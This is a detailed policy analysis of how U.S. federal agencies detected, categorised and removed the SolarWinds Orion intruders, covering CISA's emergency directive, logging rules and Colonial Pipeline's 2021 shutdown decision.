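CISA added that such blocking would not stop every type of intrusion and that some agencies might not be able to use it. Experts interviewed by SC Media argued that blocking alone would not have kept the attackers out. Attackers who find one route closed may try another. For example, an agency might reasonably have allowed Orion to contact only SolarWinds, but the attackers were already inside SolarWinds and might have used that connection. Mandia's reply to Wyden at the Senate hearing fits this view, since his firm's testers can change their methods when something blocks their simulated attacks. Wyden was right about the malware that the attackers actually used, but it is much less certain that the same rule would have defeated a determined intelligence service.

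CISA could have pressed agencies on this by issuing a binding operational directive. It told Wyden that ordering specific settings "on a broad scale" would be impractical because agencies' needs differ so much. That is a fair objection to one firewall rule for every federal server, but a weaker one to a directive limited to servers like Orion's, which have privileged access to many other machines and seldom need to connect to unfamiliar internet addresses. Enforcement would still have been difficult. CISA had long urged agencies to segment their internal networks so that intruders could not move freely, but it could not tell Wyden what share of them had done so.

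Blocking outbound connections would also have protected an agency without necessarily exposing the campaign. A firewall log showing a network-monitoring server repeatedly trying to reach an unknown address is a valuable clue, but someone has to read it and investigate.

CISA's preferred remedy was endpoint detection and response, software that records what programs do on machines inside the network, such as servers and employees' computers, and flags suspicious behavior. It could have caught Orion doing something unusual, such as starting an unfamiliar program, even though the domain Orion contacted was new. In 2021 CISA planned to speed up the move to endpoint monitoring with $650 million from that year's pandemic relief law.

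There is no good evidence that endpoint monitoring would have caught the SolarWinds intrusion in the spring or summer of 2020. The attackers preferred real credentials to malware, which left less for such software to flag. FireEye's discovery suggests that monitoring accounts, and checking unusual changes with their owners, may have been at least as useful as monitoring machines.

Agencies also need to keep logs long enough to trace an intrusion back to its start. GAO found that some agencies kept log data for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. On the day of CISA's emergency directive, an agency with 180 days of logs had records going back only to mid-June 2020. If it had installed an infected update in April, it would already have lost the record of its first contact with the attackers.

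Pooling reports of odd behavior offered the best chance of discovering the intrusion earlier. If one office had held the government agency's May report and whatever Volexity and other investigators had found by June 2020, and had noticed then that Orion was the common factor, it would have discovered the intrusion about five months before FireEye did. That would have cut federal defenders' detection lag from seven or eight months to between two and three. Customers who had not yet installed the infected updates could have avoided them.

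The argument that pooling reports would have exposed the intrusion relies on hindsight. Large organizations see unexplained behavior all the time, and most of it turns out to be harmless. A pool of every oddity from 101 agencies and thousands of companies would have been full of false leads, and analysts would have needed to know which victims ran Orion before they could suspect it. Microsoft's federal contracts would also have kept some useful information out of the pool. SolarWinds had in effect already pooled two customers' reports, and it did not find the malicious code. Pooling would have worked only if the people receiving the reports had time to investigate them and no stake in a reassuring answer.

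### EINSTEIN's successors

CISA has replaced most of EINSTEIN with several separate programs. In 2023 it planned to move the system's core infrastructure, analysis and information sharing into a new Cyber Analytic and Data System, while the intrusion detection and blocking tools stayed in the old program for 2024. The Biden administration requested $425 million for the new system in the 2024 budget. CISA retired EINSTEIN 2 and EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated during 2024. In September 2025 it was still using EINSTEIN 1 to record traffic between civilian agencies and the internet, and described it as a common baseline that agencies should not rely on as their main way to detect intruders.

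The new system analyzes data and depends on other tools to collect it. CISA's *Cyber Analytic and Data System* describes software that combines data from different sources and helps the agency's analysts find trends and serious vulnerabilities. This comes closer to pooled reporting than EINSTEIN did, at least for data that CISA already receives.

The collecting falls largely to Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a program that gives agencies security tools for their own networks. The tools include endpoint detection and response and protection for data and cloud services, according to testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2023). The program also gives agencies a central list of the devices on their networks. In 2020, a list that also covered software would have helped CISA see which agencies ran Orion, and so recognize Orion as the link between separate reports.

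CISA also offers agencies a protective service for the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The service refuses to look up domains that analysts have marked as malicious. Like EINSTEIN's signatures, it would not have helped against the domain used in the SolarWinds intrusion, because nobody had marked that domain as malicious in April 2020.

The Trump administration's 2027 budget request would spend $66 million more on purchases for Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation and cut the Cyber Analytic and Data System by 55 percent, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would also cut about $29 million from two programs for working with outside partners, including the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021 to plan cyber defense with companies and other governments. CISA expected more efficient contracts to make up for the $29 million cut.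 If Congress agreed, agencies would collect more data from their own machines, but CISA would have less money to combine it. In 2020, the clues that existed about the SolarWinds intrusion were held by different organizations.

These arrangements may change again. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October 2026 that CISA would spend a year reviewing its capabilities as it rebuilt after staffing cuts.

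## Finding out who had been breached

In mid-December 2020, SolarWinds could estimate how many customers might have an infected copy of Orion, but no defender knew which networks the attackers had gone on to exploit. Investigators needed months to find out, and some agencies had not kept the necessary records.

### What an infected update proved

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers might have received the infected software and that the attackers exploited fewer than 100 of them, so roughly one infected installation in 180 meant a real breach. In the other cases, the hidden file at most contacted the attackers, who did nothing more with it.

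The 18,000 figure is an upper limit because it includes customers who could have downloaded the update but never installed it. If only half of the 18,000 installed it, the odds would be about one in 90.

Federal agencies were at much higher risk, because the attackers chose customers for their intelligence value. GAO examined what 23 major civilian agencies had told CISA. Four either gave no answer or said they had no network where the attackers could have been active. Five of the other 19, more than one in four, had seen suspicious activity. Suspicious activity does not prove a breach, and 19 agencies are a small sample, but a department that found the infected file still had little reason to be reassured by the worldwide average.

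### CISA's three categories

To separate exposed networks from breached ones, CISA set out three categories in *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert it first published on December 17, 2020, and revised until the following April.

| Category | What the evidence shows | What CISA advised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The malicious file was never on the network | Ordinary good security |
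| 2 | The file was there and may have contacted the attackers' domain, but nothing further happened | Rebuild Orion, change its passwords and keep monitoring |
| 3 | The file was there and the attackers went further | Treat the network as breached and remove the attackers |

The categories apply to networks, so one department could have networks in all three. If machines trusted the Orion server or shared any account with it, CISA counted them as part of the same network.

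A network moved from category 1 to category 2 when its owner found the malicious file, even if the file had never contacted anyone. To move it to category 3, investigators needed evidence of a further step. An infected server first made contact by looking up an address in the domain name system, and the attackers could use the reply to send it to a second domain or address. CISA therefore warned organizations that contact with the original domain alone did not show that the attackers had used their backdoor. A reply that redirected the server, followed by traffic to the new address, was much stronger evidence. So was the use of forged login tokens, which let the attackers into cloud services as if they were employees.

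CISA also put a network in category 3 if an infected server had been contacting the domain but abruptly stopped before December 14, 2020, and the organization's own defenders had not caused the stop. The attackers may have moved such a server to another channel. A stop after December 15 meant little, because by then private companies had redirected the domain.

To claim category 2, an organization had to verify through comprehensive monitoring and analysis that no attacker activity had followed the first contact, which an agency without logs could not do. A category 2 agency could rebuild Orion and resume using it. A category 3 agency had to disconnect its network from the internet for three to five days while it removed the attackers, according to CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*.

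Category 3 was even worse for an agency with missing records. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told agencies to assume that the attackers held the most powerful credentials on the Orion server, unless the agency could show that all of its credential activity was harmless. An agency with thin records therefore had some reason to prefer category 2. GAO reported no case of an agency deliberately understating its category, but GAO was relying on the agencies' own answers.

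### Likely victims in the domain traffic

Outside analysts could identify some victims without access to anyone's network. Each infected server looked up an address under the attackers' domain, and part of that address was an encoded form of the victim's internal network name. Some security companies archive domain lookups from around the internet, and once researchers worked out the encoding in December 2020, they could decode the names in the archived lookups.

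The resulting lists showed whose infected servers had contacted the attackers, but that contact alone only put a network in category 2. To pick out likely victims, analysts looked for replies that had directed a server to a second address. CISA told network owners to look for the same evidence, but the analysts found it in other people's records, where an agency that had kept no logs might still appear.

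The method could not identify every victim, because an internal network name does not always identify its owner and no archive holds every lookup. It also missed organizations that the attackers had entered without using Orion.

### What 23 agencies reported

After issuing its December 2020 directive, CISA required civilian agencies to report what they had found. GAO's 23 agencies are the major civilian ones. The Defense Department did not have to report to CISA.

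| Question | Yes | No | Not applicable, no response or unable to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agency observe anomalous activity on its networks? | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Did it perform forensic analysis? | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Did it have enough records to know what had happened over the past 180 days? | 11 | 6 | 6 |

More than a third of the 17 agencies that gave a clear answer about their records could not reconstruct what had happened. Even the agencies that said they could were answering only for a 180-day period, which did not go back as far as April 2020.

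The answers from the 14 agencies that saw nothing are the hardest to interpret. GAO did not publish the answers agency by agency, so it is unclear how many of the 14 also lacked records. Six agencies lacked records and only five had seen anything unusual, so at least one agency probably reported seeing nothing without the data to be sure. The exception would be if one of the six had no exposed network.

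A yes answer is also ambiguous. CISA's definition of anomalous activity covered both routine and unexpected events that could compromise security, from stolen passwords to an intruder moving between machines, and agencies may have applied it differently. The five blanks on forensic analysis could mean that an agency had no infected software to examine, had not done the work, or had skipped the question.

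Self-reported data of this kind is fairly good evidence of problems that agencies admitted, since they had little reason to invent them, but a lack of reported problems is poor evidence that nothing happened. Agencies' own inspectors general had already given reason for doubt, judging only seven of 23 civilian agencies to have effective security programs in fiscal year 2020, according to GAO's *Hacks Bring New Urgency to Moves by Congress and Agencies* (2022).

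Of the 24 major agencies, a count that includes Defense, 12 reviewed their own performance and shared lessons with GAO. Log gaps had slowed eight of them, and five said their existing tools were inadequate, so they had to buy new ones or reconfigure what they had. The other 12 had not completed and supplied reviews when GAO asked, and they may have been better or worse prepared.

### Why only five declared a major incident

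Five of the 24 agencies reported SolarWinds to Congress as a "major incident". The White House budget office defined the term using the same test of likely harm that PPD-41 uses for a significant cyber incident. A breach of personal information also qualified if it was likely to cause such harm, and an agency had to declare a major incident if the breach involved unauthorized access to the data of 100,000 people or more. An intrusion alone did not qualify, and each agency decided whether its own case did.

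Two of the other 19 agencies told GAO that nobody had compromised their information or successfully exploited their systems. A third had searched for signs of the attackers and concluded that the incident did not meet the definition of a major incident. The remaining 16 said they had not declared one and did not explain why.

Many of the 16 may have had good reasons. Some probably never ran an infected version of Orion, and others may have found the file with no sign that the attackers had used it. But some of the undeclared cases may have been real breaches. If all nine federal agencies that the attackers compromised were among the 24, at least four of them did not declare a major incident.

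The number of major incident declarations is a poor guide to the number of victims, partly because the definition depends on likely harm. Espionage often does no visible damage, and an agency that cannot tell which emails an intruder read will struggle to show that harm is likely. Officials who were unsure also had an incentive to wait, because an agency had to notify Congress and its inspector general within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident had occurred.

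### How the official count changed

In the first days, the public learned the names of victims from the press. Cisco's security research group, Talos, noted reports that the attackers had targeted the Treasury and Commerce departments. Officials and SolarWinds gave totals over the following months.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 14, 2020 | SolarWinds, in a filing to investors | Fewer than 18,000 customers may have installed an infected update |
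| January 5, 2021 | The coordination group's agencies | About 18,000 customers affected; fewer than ten federal agencies compromised by further activity |
| February 17, 2021 | Anne Neuberger, who led the federal response | Nine federal agencies and about 100 companies compromised |

The total fell from thousands to about a hundred mainly because officials had started counting breaches instead of installations. The number of breached federal agencies hardly changed, going from "fewer than ten" to nine in six weeks, so investigators had identified most of the federal victims they would name within about three weeks of CISA's directive.

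The count of nine agencies does not match the five that reported anomalous activity to CISA. Some of the nine may have been outside GAO's group of 23. Investigators may also have had evidence from companies or intelligence sources that an agency could not find in its own logs. GAO does not explain the difference, and the government did not publish an official list of the nine at the time.

### Victims with no link to SolarWinds

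At the end of January 2021, CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told the *Wall Street Journal* that about 30 percent of the victims, in government and the private sector, had no direct connection to SolarWinds.

CISA's written record supports the general claim but not the percentage. In its original alert of December 17, which the security firm DefendEdge reposted, CISA stated flatly that Orion was not the attackers' only way in. A day later it softened this to say that it was investigating other routes. By January 6, 2021, it had evidence that in some cases the attackers had guessed passwords, tried common passwords across many accounts, or used poorly secured administrator credentials through remote-access services. Some victims did not use Orion, and others had it but showed no sign that the attackers had exploited it.

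The 30 percent is a rough figure because of two possible errors, either of which would make it too high. Investigators linked many of these cases to the campaign by the attackers' methods, which another group might also have used. They were also still working out how the attackers had got in, and where a victim had kept few logs, they might have missed an entry through Orion and wrongly concluded that there was no link.

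If 30 percent of victims had no link to SolarWinds, and Neuberger's total of about 109 agencies and companies included victims of every kind, then only about 76 were breached through Orion. The chance that an infected installation led to a breach would fall from one in 180 to about one in 240. If SolarWinds' estimate of fewer than 100 covered only customers breached through Orion, the same 30 percent share would mean the whole campaign had up to about 140 victims.

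The more serious effect was on organizations that had never used Orion. The estimate had not counted them, and CISA now told them not to assume they were safe. If Wales was right, a search limited to Orion customers would have missed nearly a third of the victims.

### Federal log-keeping since 2021

In August 2021 the budget office ordered agencies to keep better logs, as President Biden's executive order of that May had required. Its memorandum, M-21-31, rated agencies on four tiers, from "not effective" to "advanced". Agencies had 60 days to assess themselves and a year to reach the basic tier, according to Nextgov's *OMB Provides Tiered Instructions on Logging Requirements in Executive Order* (2021). They had until August 2023 to reach the top tier.

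Cost had been part of the problem. Nextgov reported that only certain software licenses included full logging, and that Microsoft had since offered its government cloud customers a free one-year trial of its advanced tools. During the SolarWinds response, CISA had found that some kinds of access to Microsoft's cloud left no log under cheaper licenses.

Most agencies missed the deadline by a long way. *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (GAO, 2023), the main government-wide audit, found that by August 2023 three of 23 agencies had reached the advanced tier, three were at the basic tier, and 17 were still "not effective". The three advanced agencies were the Agriculture Department, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration, according to GAO slides published by the National Academies. Officials at Agriculture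 and the Small Business Administration credited work that had begun before the memorandum, so the memorandum only partly explains even these successes.

Agencies did better with endpoint detection and response. All 23 had begun to install it, and 16 reported that it covered at least 80 percent of their machines. The agencies blamed their wider difficulties on a lack of staff, technical problems with logging and limits on sharing threat information.

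The tiers probably understate the improvement, since an agency could keep many more logs than in 2020 and still fail one of the basic requirements. Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) reported that agencies had made strides in how much log data they kept. But in May 2026 all 19 of GAO's recommendations on logging were still open because agencies, including the Homeland Security, Justice and Treasury departments, had not supplied enough evidence to close them.

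That month the budget office abandoned the 2021 standard. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, the office's director, Vought (2026), wrote that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had been neither practical nor cost-effective for most agencies. The old rule required 12 months of priority logs in active storage and 18 months in cold storage, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. The new minimum is six months of searchable logs, with a full year retrievable from storage.

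If the new minimum had been in force and met in December 2020, an agency could have retrieved the record of its Orion server's first contact with the attackers in April 2020, though fetching it from an archive would have taken time. The agency would have had no record of an intruder who arrived before December 2019, as the attackers did at SolarWinds itself.

The new memorandum is also inconsistent about how many months of searchable logs agencies need. It sets the minimum at six, but an agency can reach its "advanced" level with only three. Agencies must reach that level by July 2027, 320 days after CISA published its logging guide in August 2026.

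Vought also addressed the weakness of self-reporting. When officials know or suspect a breach of a federal network, agencies must give their logs to CISA and the FBI on request, as far as the law allows. Investigators could then check an agency's answer against its logs, if it had kept them. The requirement does not cover national security systems or those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

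## The order to disconnect SolarWinds Orion

On the evening of December 13, 2020, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect Orion from their networks and to confirm by noon the next day that they had. According to SC Media, the order followed a Reuters report that hackers had taken information from the Treasury and from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. Nobody yet knew which agencies the attackers had chosen to exploit, so the order covered every civilian agency with a suspect version.

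### The legal power

Congress created the power to issue emergency directives in December 2015. Under the statute, in govinfo's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, the Secretary of Homeland Security may direct an agency's head to take "any lawful action" in operating the system concerned when a known or reasonably suspected threat poses a substantial danger to the agency's information security. Another law delegates this power to CISA's director. The Orion order was CISA's fifth emergency directive, according to the agency's *Supply Chain Compromise*.

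CISA must notify the White House budget office and the head of each affected agency as soon as it issues a directive, but it does not need their consent. Congress required it to state its reasons, use the least intrusive means possible and keep the directive in force for the shortest practicable period. The president can direct how the department uses the power.

The law requires agencies to comply with the order, but the budget office is responsible for enforcing it, so CISA depends on that office if an agency refuses.

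### What agencies had to do by Monday noon

CISA's *ED 21-01* named Orion releases 2019.4 through 2020.2.1 HF1 ("HF" means hotfix, a small urgent update). Agencies had to take these steps:

- If they had the expertise to do so immediately, copy the memory or operating systems of their Orion servers, check for new accounts and search stored network traffic for unfamiliar domains.
- Disconnect or power down the servers, block their traffic with the outside world and remove any accounts or footholds the attackers had created.
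- By noon Eastern time on December 14, tell CISA if they had found either of two malicious files.
- By the same hour, have the department's chief information officer attest that the servers were off or disconnected.
- After removing every known foothold, treat all the machines that Orion monitored as compromised, rebuild them and reset every password that Orion used or stored.

CISA told agencies to copy data before disconnecting because a computer loses the contents of its memory when it loses power, including any trace of malware that ran only there. Agencies without the trained staff and tools to do this had to disconnect immediately, because CISA was willing to lose some evidence to cut the attackers off quickly.

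The original order let agencies choose between disconnecting a server and powering it down. CISA later clarified that agencies should take the server off the network but leave it on if they could make a forensic copy or were looking for a contractor who could. Other agencies were to switch the server off. This guidance came too late for any agency that had shut its server down on the first night but could have hired someone to examine it the following week.

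### The price of disconnecting

Agencies used Orion to monitor their own networks, and they had to disconnect it just as they began searching those networks for intruders from a foreign intelligence service. CISA judged that disconnection was the only known way to stop the attack. It acknowledged the drawback on January 6, when it told agencies to balance the risks of running Orion against its benefits for "agency network visibility".

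How much monitoring an agency lost depended on its other tools and on how long Orion stayed off. Some agencies with clean versions could reconnect after five days. Those with an infected version had to wait at least 24 days, until CISA published terms for rebuilding it. Agencies with evidence of a deeper breach needed to consult CISA first.

The first order was broader than necessary, since only some of the releases it named contained the malicious code. That breadth is in some tension with the duty to use the least intrusive means, but the duty applies "under the circumstances", and on December 13 CISA could not safely tell clean releases from infected ones. Waiting for a precise list would have left infected servers running for up to five more days.

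The order also required agencies to cut Orion servers off from the internet. CISA had thus already ordered a specific firewall setting for one product when it told Senator Wyden in June 2021 that ordering such settings on a broad scale would be impractical.

### Four revisions

CISA revised its instructions four times as it learned more.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2020 | Separates infected from clean releases and lets agencies reconnect some clean ones |
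| December 30, 2020 | Requires every Orion server still in use to run a release that the NSA has checked |
| January 6, 2021 | Lets agencies without signs of a deeper breach rebuild Orion, and sets security conditions |
| April 22, 2021 | Requires breached agencies to investigate further and remove the attackers |

The first revision, preserved in CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance*, narrowed the overly broad original order. It also told agencies that could neither examine an infected server nor search for signs of the attackers to assume a breach and report it. Because CISA still banned installing SolarWinds' patches, an agency that reconnected a clean but old release had to run software with known flaws and formally accept the risk. The lists of infected and clean releases also left out 2020.2.1 HF1, the newest release named in the original order, so agencies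 running it had no clear guidance.

CISA reversed its position on patches twelve days later. The NSA had examined a new release, 2020.2.1 HF2, and verified that it did not contain the malicious code. On December 30, CISA gave agencies until the close of business the next day to install it on any Orion server still connected to their networks.

The January revision removed the most burdensome part of the original order, the duty to rebuild every machine that Orion monitored. In a large department, that could have meant most of the network. Agencies now had to rebuild Orion itself and change the passwords it had used. CISA gave no reason. It may have concluded that agencies could not meet the original demand, or that investigators could now tell which machines the attackers had touched.

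CISA also warned that the checked release might not be safe, because the attackers had been inside SolarWinds' build system and might know of other weaknesses in Orion's code. Any agency that resumed using Orion had to keep it off the public internet, store its logs separately for at least 180 days and install future updates within 48 hours. Chief information officers had to report again on January 19 and January 25.

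### Removing the attackers

The April revision applied to agencies with evidence that the attackers had continued their activity after first contact. These agencies had until noon on July 16, 2021, to comply, or 90 days from any later discovery of such activity. An agency that could not finish in time had to send CISA a detailed plan with a completion date. CISA kept the revision private for three weeks and published it on May 14 with its eviction guidance.

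That guidance divides the work into three phases. In the first, an agency maps which machines and accounts trust one another, looks for signs of the intruders and tightens its defenses. In the second, it disconnects the whole network from the internet, removes malware, rebuilds compromised machines and changes its passwords and other secrets. It must twice reset the password of the master account that issues Windows login tickets, because the network still accepts tickets made with the previous password for a time. Once leaders are confident in the work, the agency reconnects and spends about 60 days learning what normal administrator activity looks like so it can spot an intruder.

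The order of the steps mattered because attackers who still had a hidden way in could steal any new passwords. CISA told agency leaders that the work would be complex and need substantial resources, and acknowledged in the guidance that it might disrupt critical functions. The guidance listed what agencies had to do but not how to do it, and CISA encouraged them to hire outside help.

The April revision required agencies to complete the first phase, and to continue to the second only if they found further signs of the attackers. An agency with poor logs might find nothing and stop after the first phase, although the guidance told agencies to treat any credentials they could not clear as compromised.

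### What agencies completed

A CISA official told GAO that a majority of agencies with infected versions had completed the required steps and reported to CISA. Some agencies had therefore not finished everything, but they may still have disconnected Orion, since the steps also included forensic work and several reports.

CISA relied heavily on agencies' own reports of whether they had disconnected Orion. When it issued the order, it could install monitoring technology on an agency's network only if the agency asked. EINSTEIN's traffic records could show whether an Orion server was still contacting the internet, but not whether it was still connected to other machines inside the agency.

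Nineteen days later, on January 1, 2021, an amendment passed by Congress allowed CISA to hunt for threats on civilian agencies' systems without getting their permission or notifying them in advance. The same amendment let agency heads give CISA information despite other laws that might have prevented it. CISA could then check agencies' systems independently, but it still needed enough investigators to do so and could not recover logs that agencies had never kept.

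In June 2021, six months after the order, CISA reported that several agencies still had work to do. By August, a month after the deadline, GAO found that eight agencies had reported finishing the first phase of the eviction guidance. Four of them did not have to go further. The other four had carried out the eviction steps or planned to, all with deviations from CISA's instructions, so eviction may still have been pending on some networks.

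The April revision allowed deviations if agencies documented and justified them. But the guidance described every step as necessary to remove the attackers fully, so each exception needed close review. CISA was still reviewing the agencies' responses when GAO asked. GAO reported that the work had given "a degree of confidence" that the attackers were gone, but warned that they might have kept undiscovered access.

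Eight agencies reported under the April revision, which covered only agencies with evidence of deeper activity. Yet only five of the 23 civilian agencies in GAO's group had told CISA that they had seen anomalous activity. Some of the earlier answers may have been incomplete, or some of the eight may have been smaller agencies outside GAO's group or may have found the evidence later.

### Who lay outside the order

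The order did not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or "national security systems", a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence and military command. Those networks had their own managers under PPD-41, and CISA could not order those managers to disconnect Orion or report whether they had.

The order did not bind states or private firms, so most of the nearly 18,000 customers who might have received an infected update were free to ignore it. In *CISA issues Emergency Directive in Response to SolarWinds Hack* (2020), the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators (ASDWA) advised the water sector to pay close attention to the recommended measures. CISA (2021) likewise encouraged any affected organization to consider using its eviction guidance.

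The order also covered systems that contractors ran for an agency, such as cloud services, so it could reach some private companies' machines. The agency had to contact the contractor and make sure it complied.

The order also covered only one product, so the January revision told agencies to search for intrusions through the attackers' other routes.

### Three days before the coordination group

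CISA issued the order three days before the government announced the UCG for SolarWinds. It could do so because Congress had decided years earlier who could give such an order, to whom and on what grounds. Even if agencies had formed the UCG sooner, CISA would still have had to issue the order under its own statute, because PPD-41 gives the group no power to command its members.

CISA acted quickly under its standing authority because the first task was simple. It knew which product was dangerous and had jurisdiction over the agencies that had to switch it off. Later tasks required help from bodies that CISA could not command, such as the NSA's check of the new Orion release. The UCG existed by then and may have made that cooperation easier, though two agencies can work together without a formal group. The order itself did not depend on the UCG, and CISA issued the final revision three days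 after the White House announced that the group was standing down.

### Closure and later use of the power

CISA closed the directive on January 8, 2026, along with nine others. According to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*, which reproduces the agency's announcement, this was the most it had retired at once. CISA closed seven of the ten because its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities now covered the flaws they addressed, but it closed the Orion directive because it judged that the directive had achieved its purpose and that changes in practice had made it obsolete.

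The directive remained formally in force for just over five years, although the law requires such orders to be as brief as practicable. The delay probably had little effect on agencies, since the urgent work was long over, but it suggests that CISA had no firm routine for ending emergency orders.

CISA used the power again in September 2025, when it ordered agencies to act immediately against attacks on Cisco network devices. In 2026 it also relied on a standing order for urgent patching. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued that June, sets deadlines according to how dangerous a flaw is. Under the directive, CISA can set a patching deadline by adding a flaw to its catalog, without writing a new emergency directive.

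Those deadlines can be short. In September 2026 CISA gave agencies three days to fix publicly exposed systems with a Cisco flaw and required them to check for signs of a break-in, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround*. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reported that in October CISA again allowed three days, for two flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. CISA only encouraged other organizations to act, as it had in 2020.

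The catalog would have been a poor fit for Orion on December 13, 2020, because agencies had no safe update to install and the danger came from code that the attackers had planted in genuine software. An order to disconnect a product still requires something like the emergency power, or another law that covers the case.

The Department of Homeland Security used another such law in July 2026, when it ordered civilian agencies to remove products from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, the department acted under a 2018 supply chain security law after reviewing an interagency council's recommendation. Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions. That process gives agencies more chance to object than an overnight order, and it suits a lasting concern about a supplier better than an attack in progress.

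On November 30, 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents to break into organizations, including federal agencies, faster and in greater numbers. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* also cited Elastic's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Elastic sells security software, so it has an interest in stressing speed, but even an hour would be too little time for CISA to draft an order and agencies to carry it out. CISA's alert advised organizations to decide in advance which staff may act to contain an attack.

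## Colonial Pipeline's decision to shut down, and what the government could order

Congress had given CISA the power to order civilian agencies to disconnect Orion, but CISA had no such power over Colonial Pipeline. No agency ordered the company to do anything with its pipeline on May 7, 2021. A control-center supervisor shut it down, and that evening the chief executive, Joseph Blount, decided to negotiate with the attackers.

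Most of the evidence is testimony to Congress. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022) records Blount's sworn testimony on June 8, 2021. He and Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, the security firm repairing Colonial's computers, answered questions from House members the next day, and officials from CISA and the TSA testified a week later. Nearly everything publicly known about the company's reasoning that morning comes from Colonial itself.

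### The first hour

An employee found the ransom note just before 5:00 a.m. Eastern time, and the control-center supervisor then issued a stop-work order. Employees began the shutdown at 5:55 and by 6:10 had confirmed that the whole pipeline, which had about 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C., had stopped. Blount gave no exact time for the supervisor's order, so it isn't clear how much of the nearly one hour between the discovery and the start of the shutdown went into deciding and how much into preparing.

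The supervisor did not need anyone's permission. Everyone at Colonial, from Blount to the operators in the field, may stop work if they believe the system's safety is at risk. Colonial did not write this rule for cyberattacks. Blount told the senators that the company trains its staff to respond to any threat, even an extension cord someone might trip over. On May 7 the supervisor used this power to shut down the entire system. Blount had learned only that week that the entire system had never been down before, except for a couple of hours at the turn of the year 2000.

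The intruders had been inside for at least eight days when Colonial discovered them, compared with seven months or more for SolarWinds. The shorter lag did not reflect better detection, since Colonial learned of the intruders only when they demanded money. According to Utility Dive, Carmakal's written testimony dated the earliest evidence of them to April 29, when they logged in to a virtual private network with an employee's username and password. The old remote-access profile they used required a password but no second proof of identity. Blount said that the password was complicated and that the company's penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, had never found the profile.

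### Fear of malware or loss of billing

At 5:00 a.m. nobody at Colonial knew how the attackers had got in or how far they had gone. Blount testified that if there was even a one percent chance the attackers had reached the OT network, "it was worth shutting the pipeline system down". The company could not yet rule out a physical attack either. Staff drove more than 29,000 miles inspecting the line, and the company increased its flights over it. Workers also kept the pipeline under pressure so that it could restart sooner, and read the gauges manually.

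A month later Mandiant had found no evidence that the attackers had entered the OT network, and Blount said that DarkSide typically did not enter such networks. The supervisor had to decide without Mandiant's findings, so they do not make the shutdown a mistake. Blount used the one percent figure to explain the decision afterward and did not claim that anyone had calculated it that morning.

Press reports during the outage gave a different explanation. Unnamed people briefed on the matter said the attack had disabled Colonial's billing system and the company could not tell how much to charge customers. If that was the real reason, Colonial cut off much of the East Coast's fuel to protect its revenue.

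Trouble with billing is an unlikely reason for the original shutdown order. The supervisor acted under a safety rule within an hour of the ransom note's discovery, and probably had no clear idea whether the company could still send invoices. Blount also told the senators that seven finance systems, down since the morning of May 7, were only coming back that week, almost four weeks after the pipeline restarted. Colonial could evidently move fuel without those seven, but Blount did not say whether billing was among them, and the company may have repaired its billing system first.

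The reports more plausibly help explain how long the pipeline stayed shut. Blount testified that in the first week the company concentrated on the IT systems it needed to restart the line safely, but he did not list them. Colonial carries fuel that belongs to other companies, so it has to know whose fuel is in the pipe and where it should go, and the computers that hold that information are as useful for deliveries as for invoices. The company also had to scan the OT network and bring it back into operation. Colonial therefore shut the pipeline for fear of spreading malware, and damage to business computers probably kept it shut for some of the five days that followed.

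### What Colonial told the FBI and CISA

Colonial called the FBI's Atlanta office that morning. The bureau suspected DarkSide and brought in its specialists on the group, who worked from San Francisco. It told Colonial it would set up a call for later that day and include CISA. The call took place just after noon, about six hours after the pipeline had stopped.

Colonial also contacted its regulators. From then on it dealt with most of the government through the Energy Department, which the U.S. Department of Transportation described as the designated lead. Blount briefed officials every day at 5 p.m., and sometimes more often. The FBI and CISA handled the investigation separately, and Colonial told Mandiant from the start to answer their questions.

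On May 11, four days after the attack, CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told the same Senate committee that his agency was still "waiting for additional technical information" (Breaking Defense, *CISA lacks key data on Colonial hack*, 2021). Senator Rob Portman of Ohio, the committee's senior Republican, asked whether CISA still lacked what it needed to support other infrastructure companies. Wales said yes, but he called this unsurprising so early in the response and expected the information to come, according to The Washington Times (2021). ABC 17 News quoted him as saying of Colonial, "They did not contact CISA directly". CyberScoop reported that he doubted the company would have contacted CISA if the FBI had not brought his agency in.

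Blount replied in June that a joint call had been the quickest way to inform both agencies on a day when Colonial had many other calls to make. "If the FBI had not called them, we would have," he said. He added that Colonial had given both agencies indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses, that other companies can search for in their own networks.

Wales had little reason to complain that CISA heard about the attack from the FBI rather than from Colonial. PPD-41 requires the first agency that learns of an incident to tell the others, and the FBI did so the same day. Both sides can only guess what Colonial would have done without the FBI.

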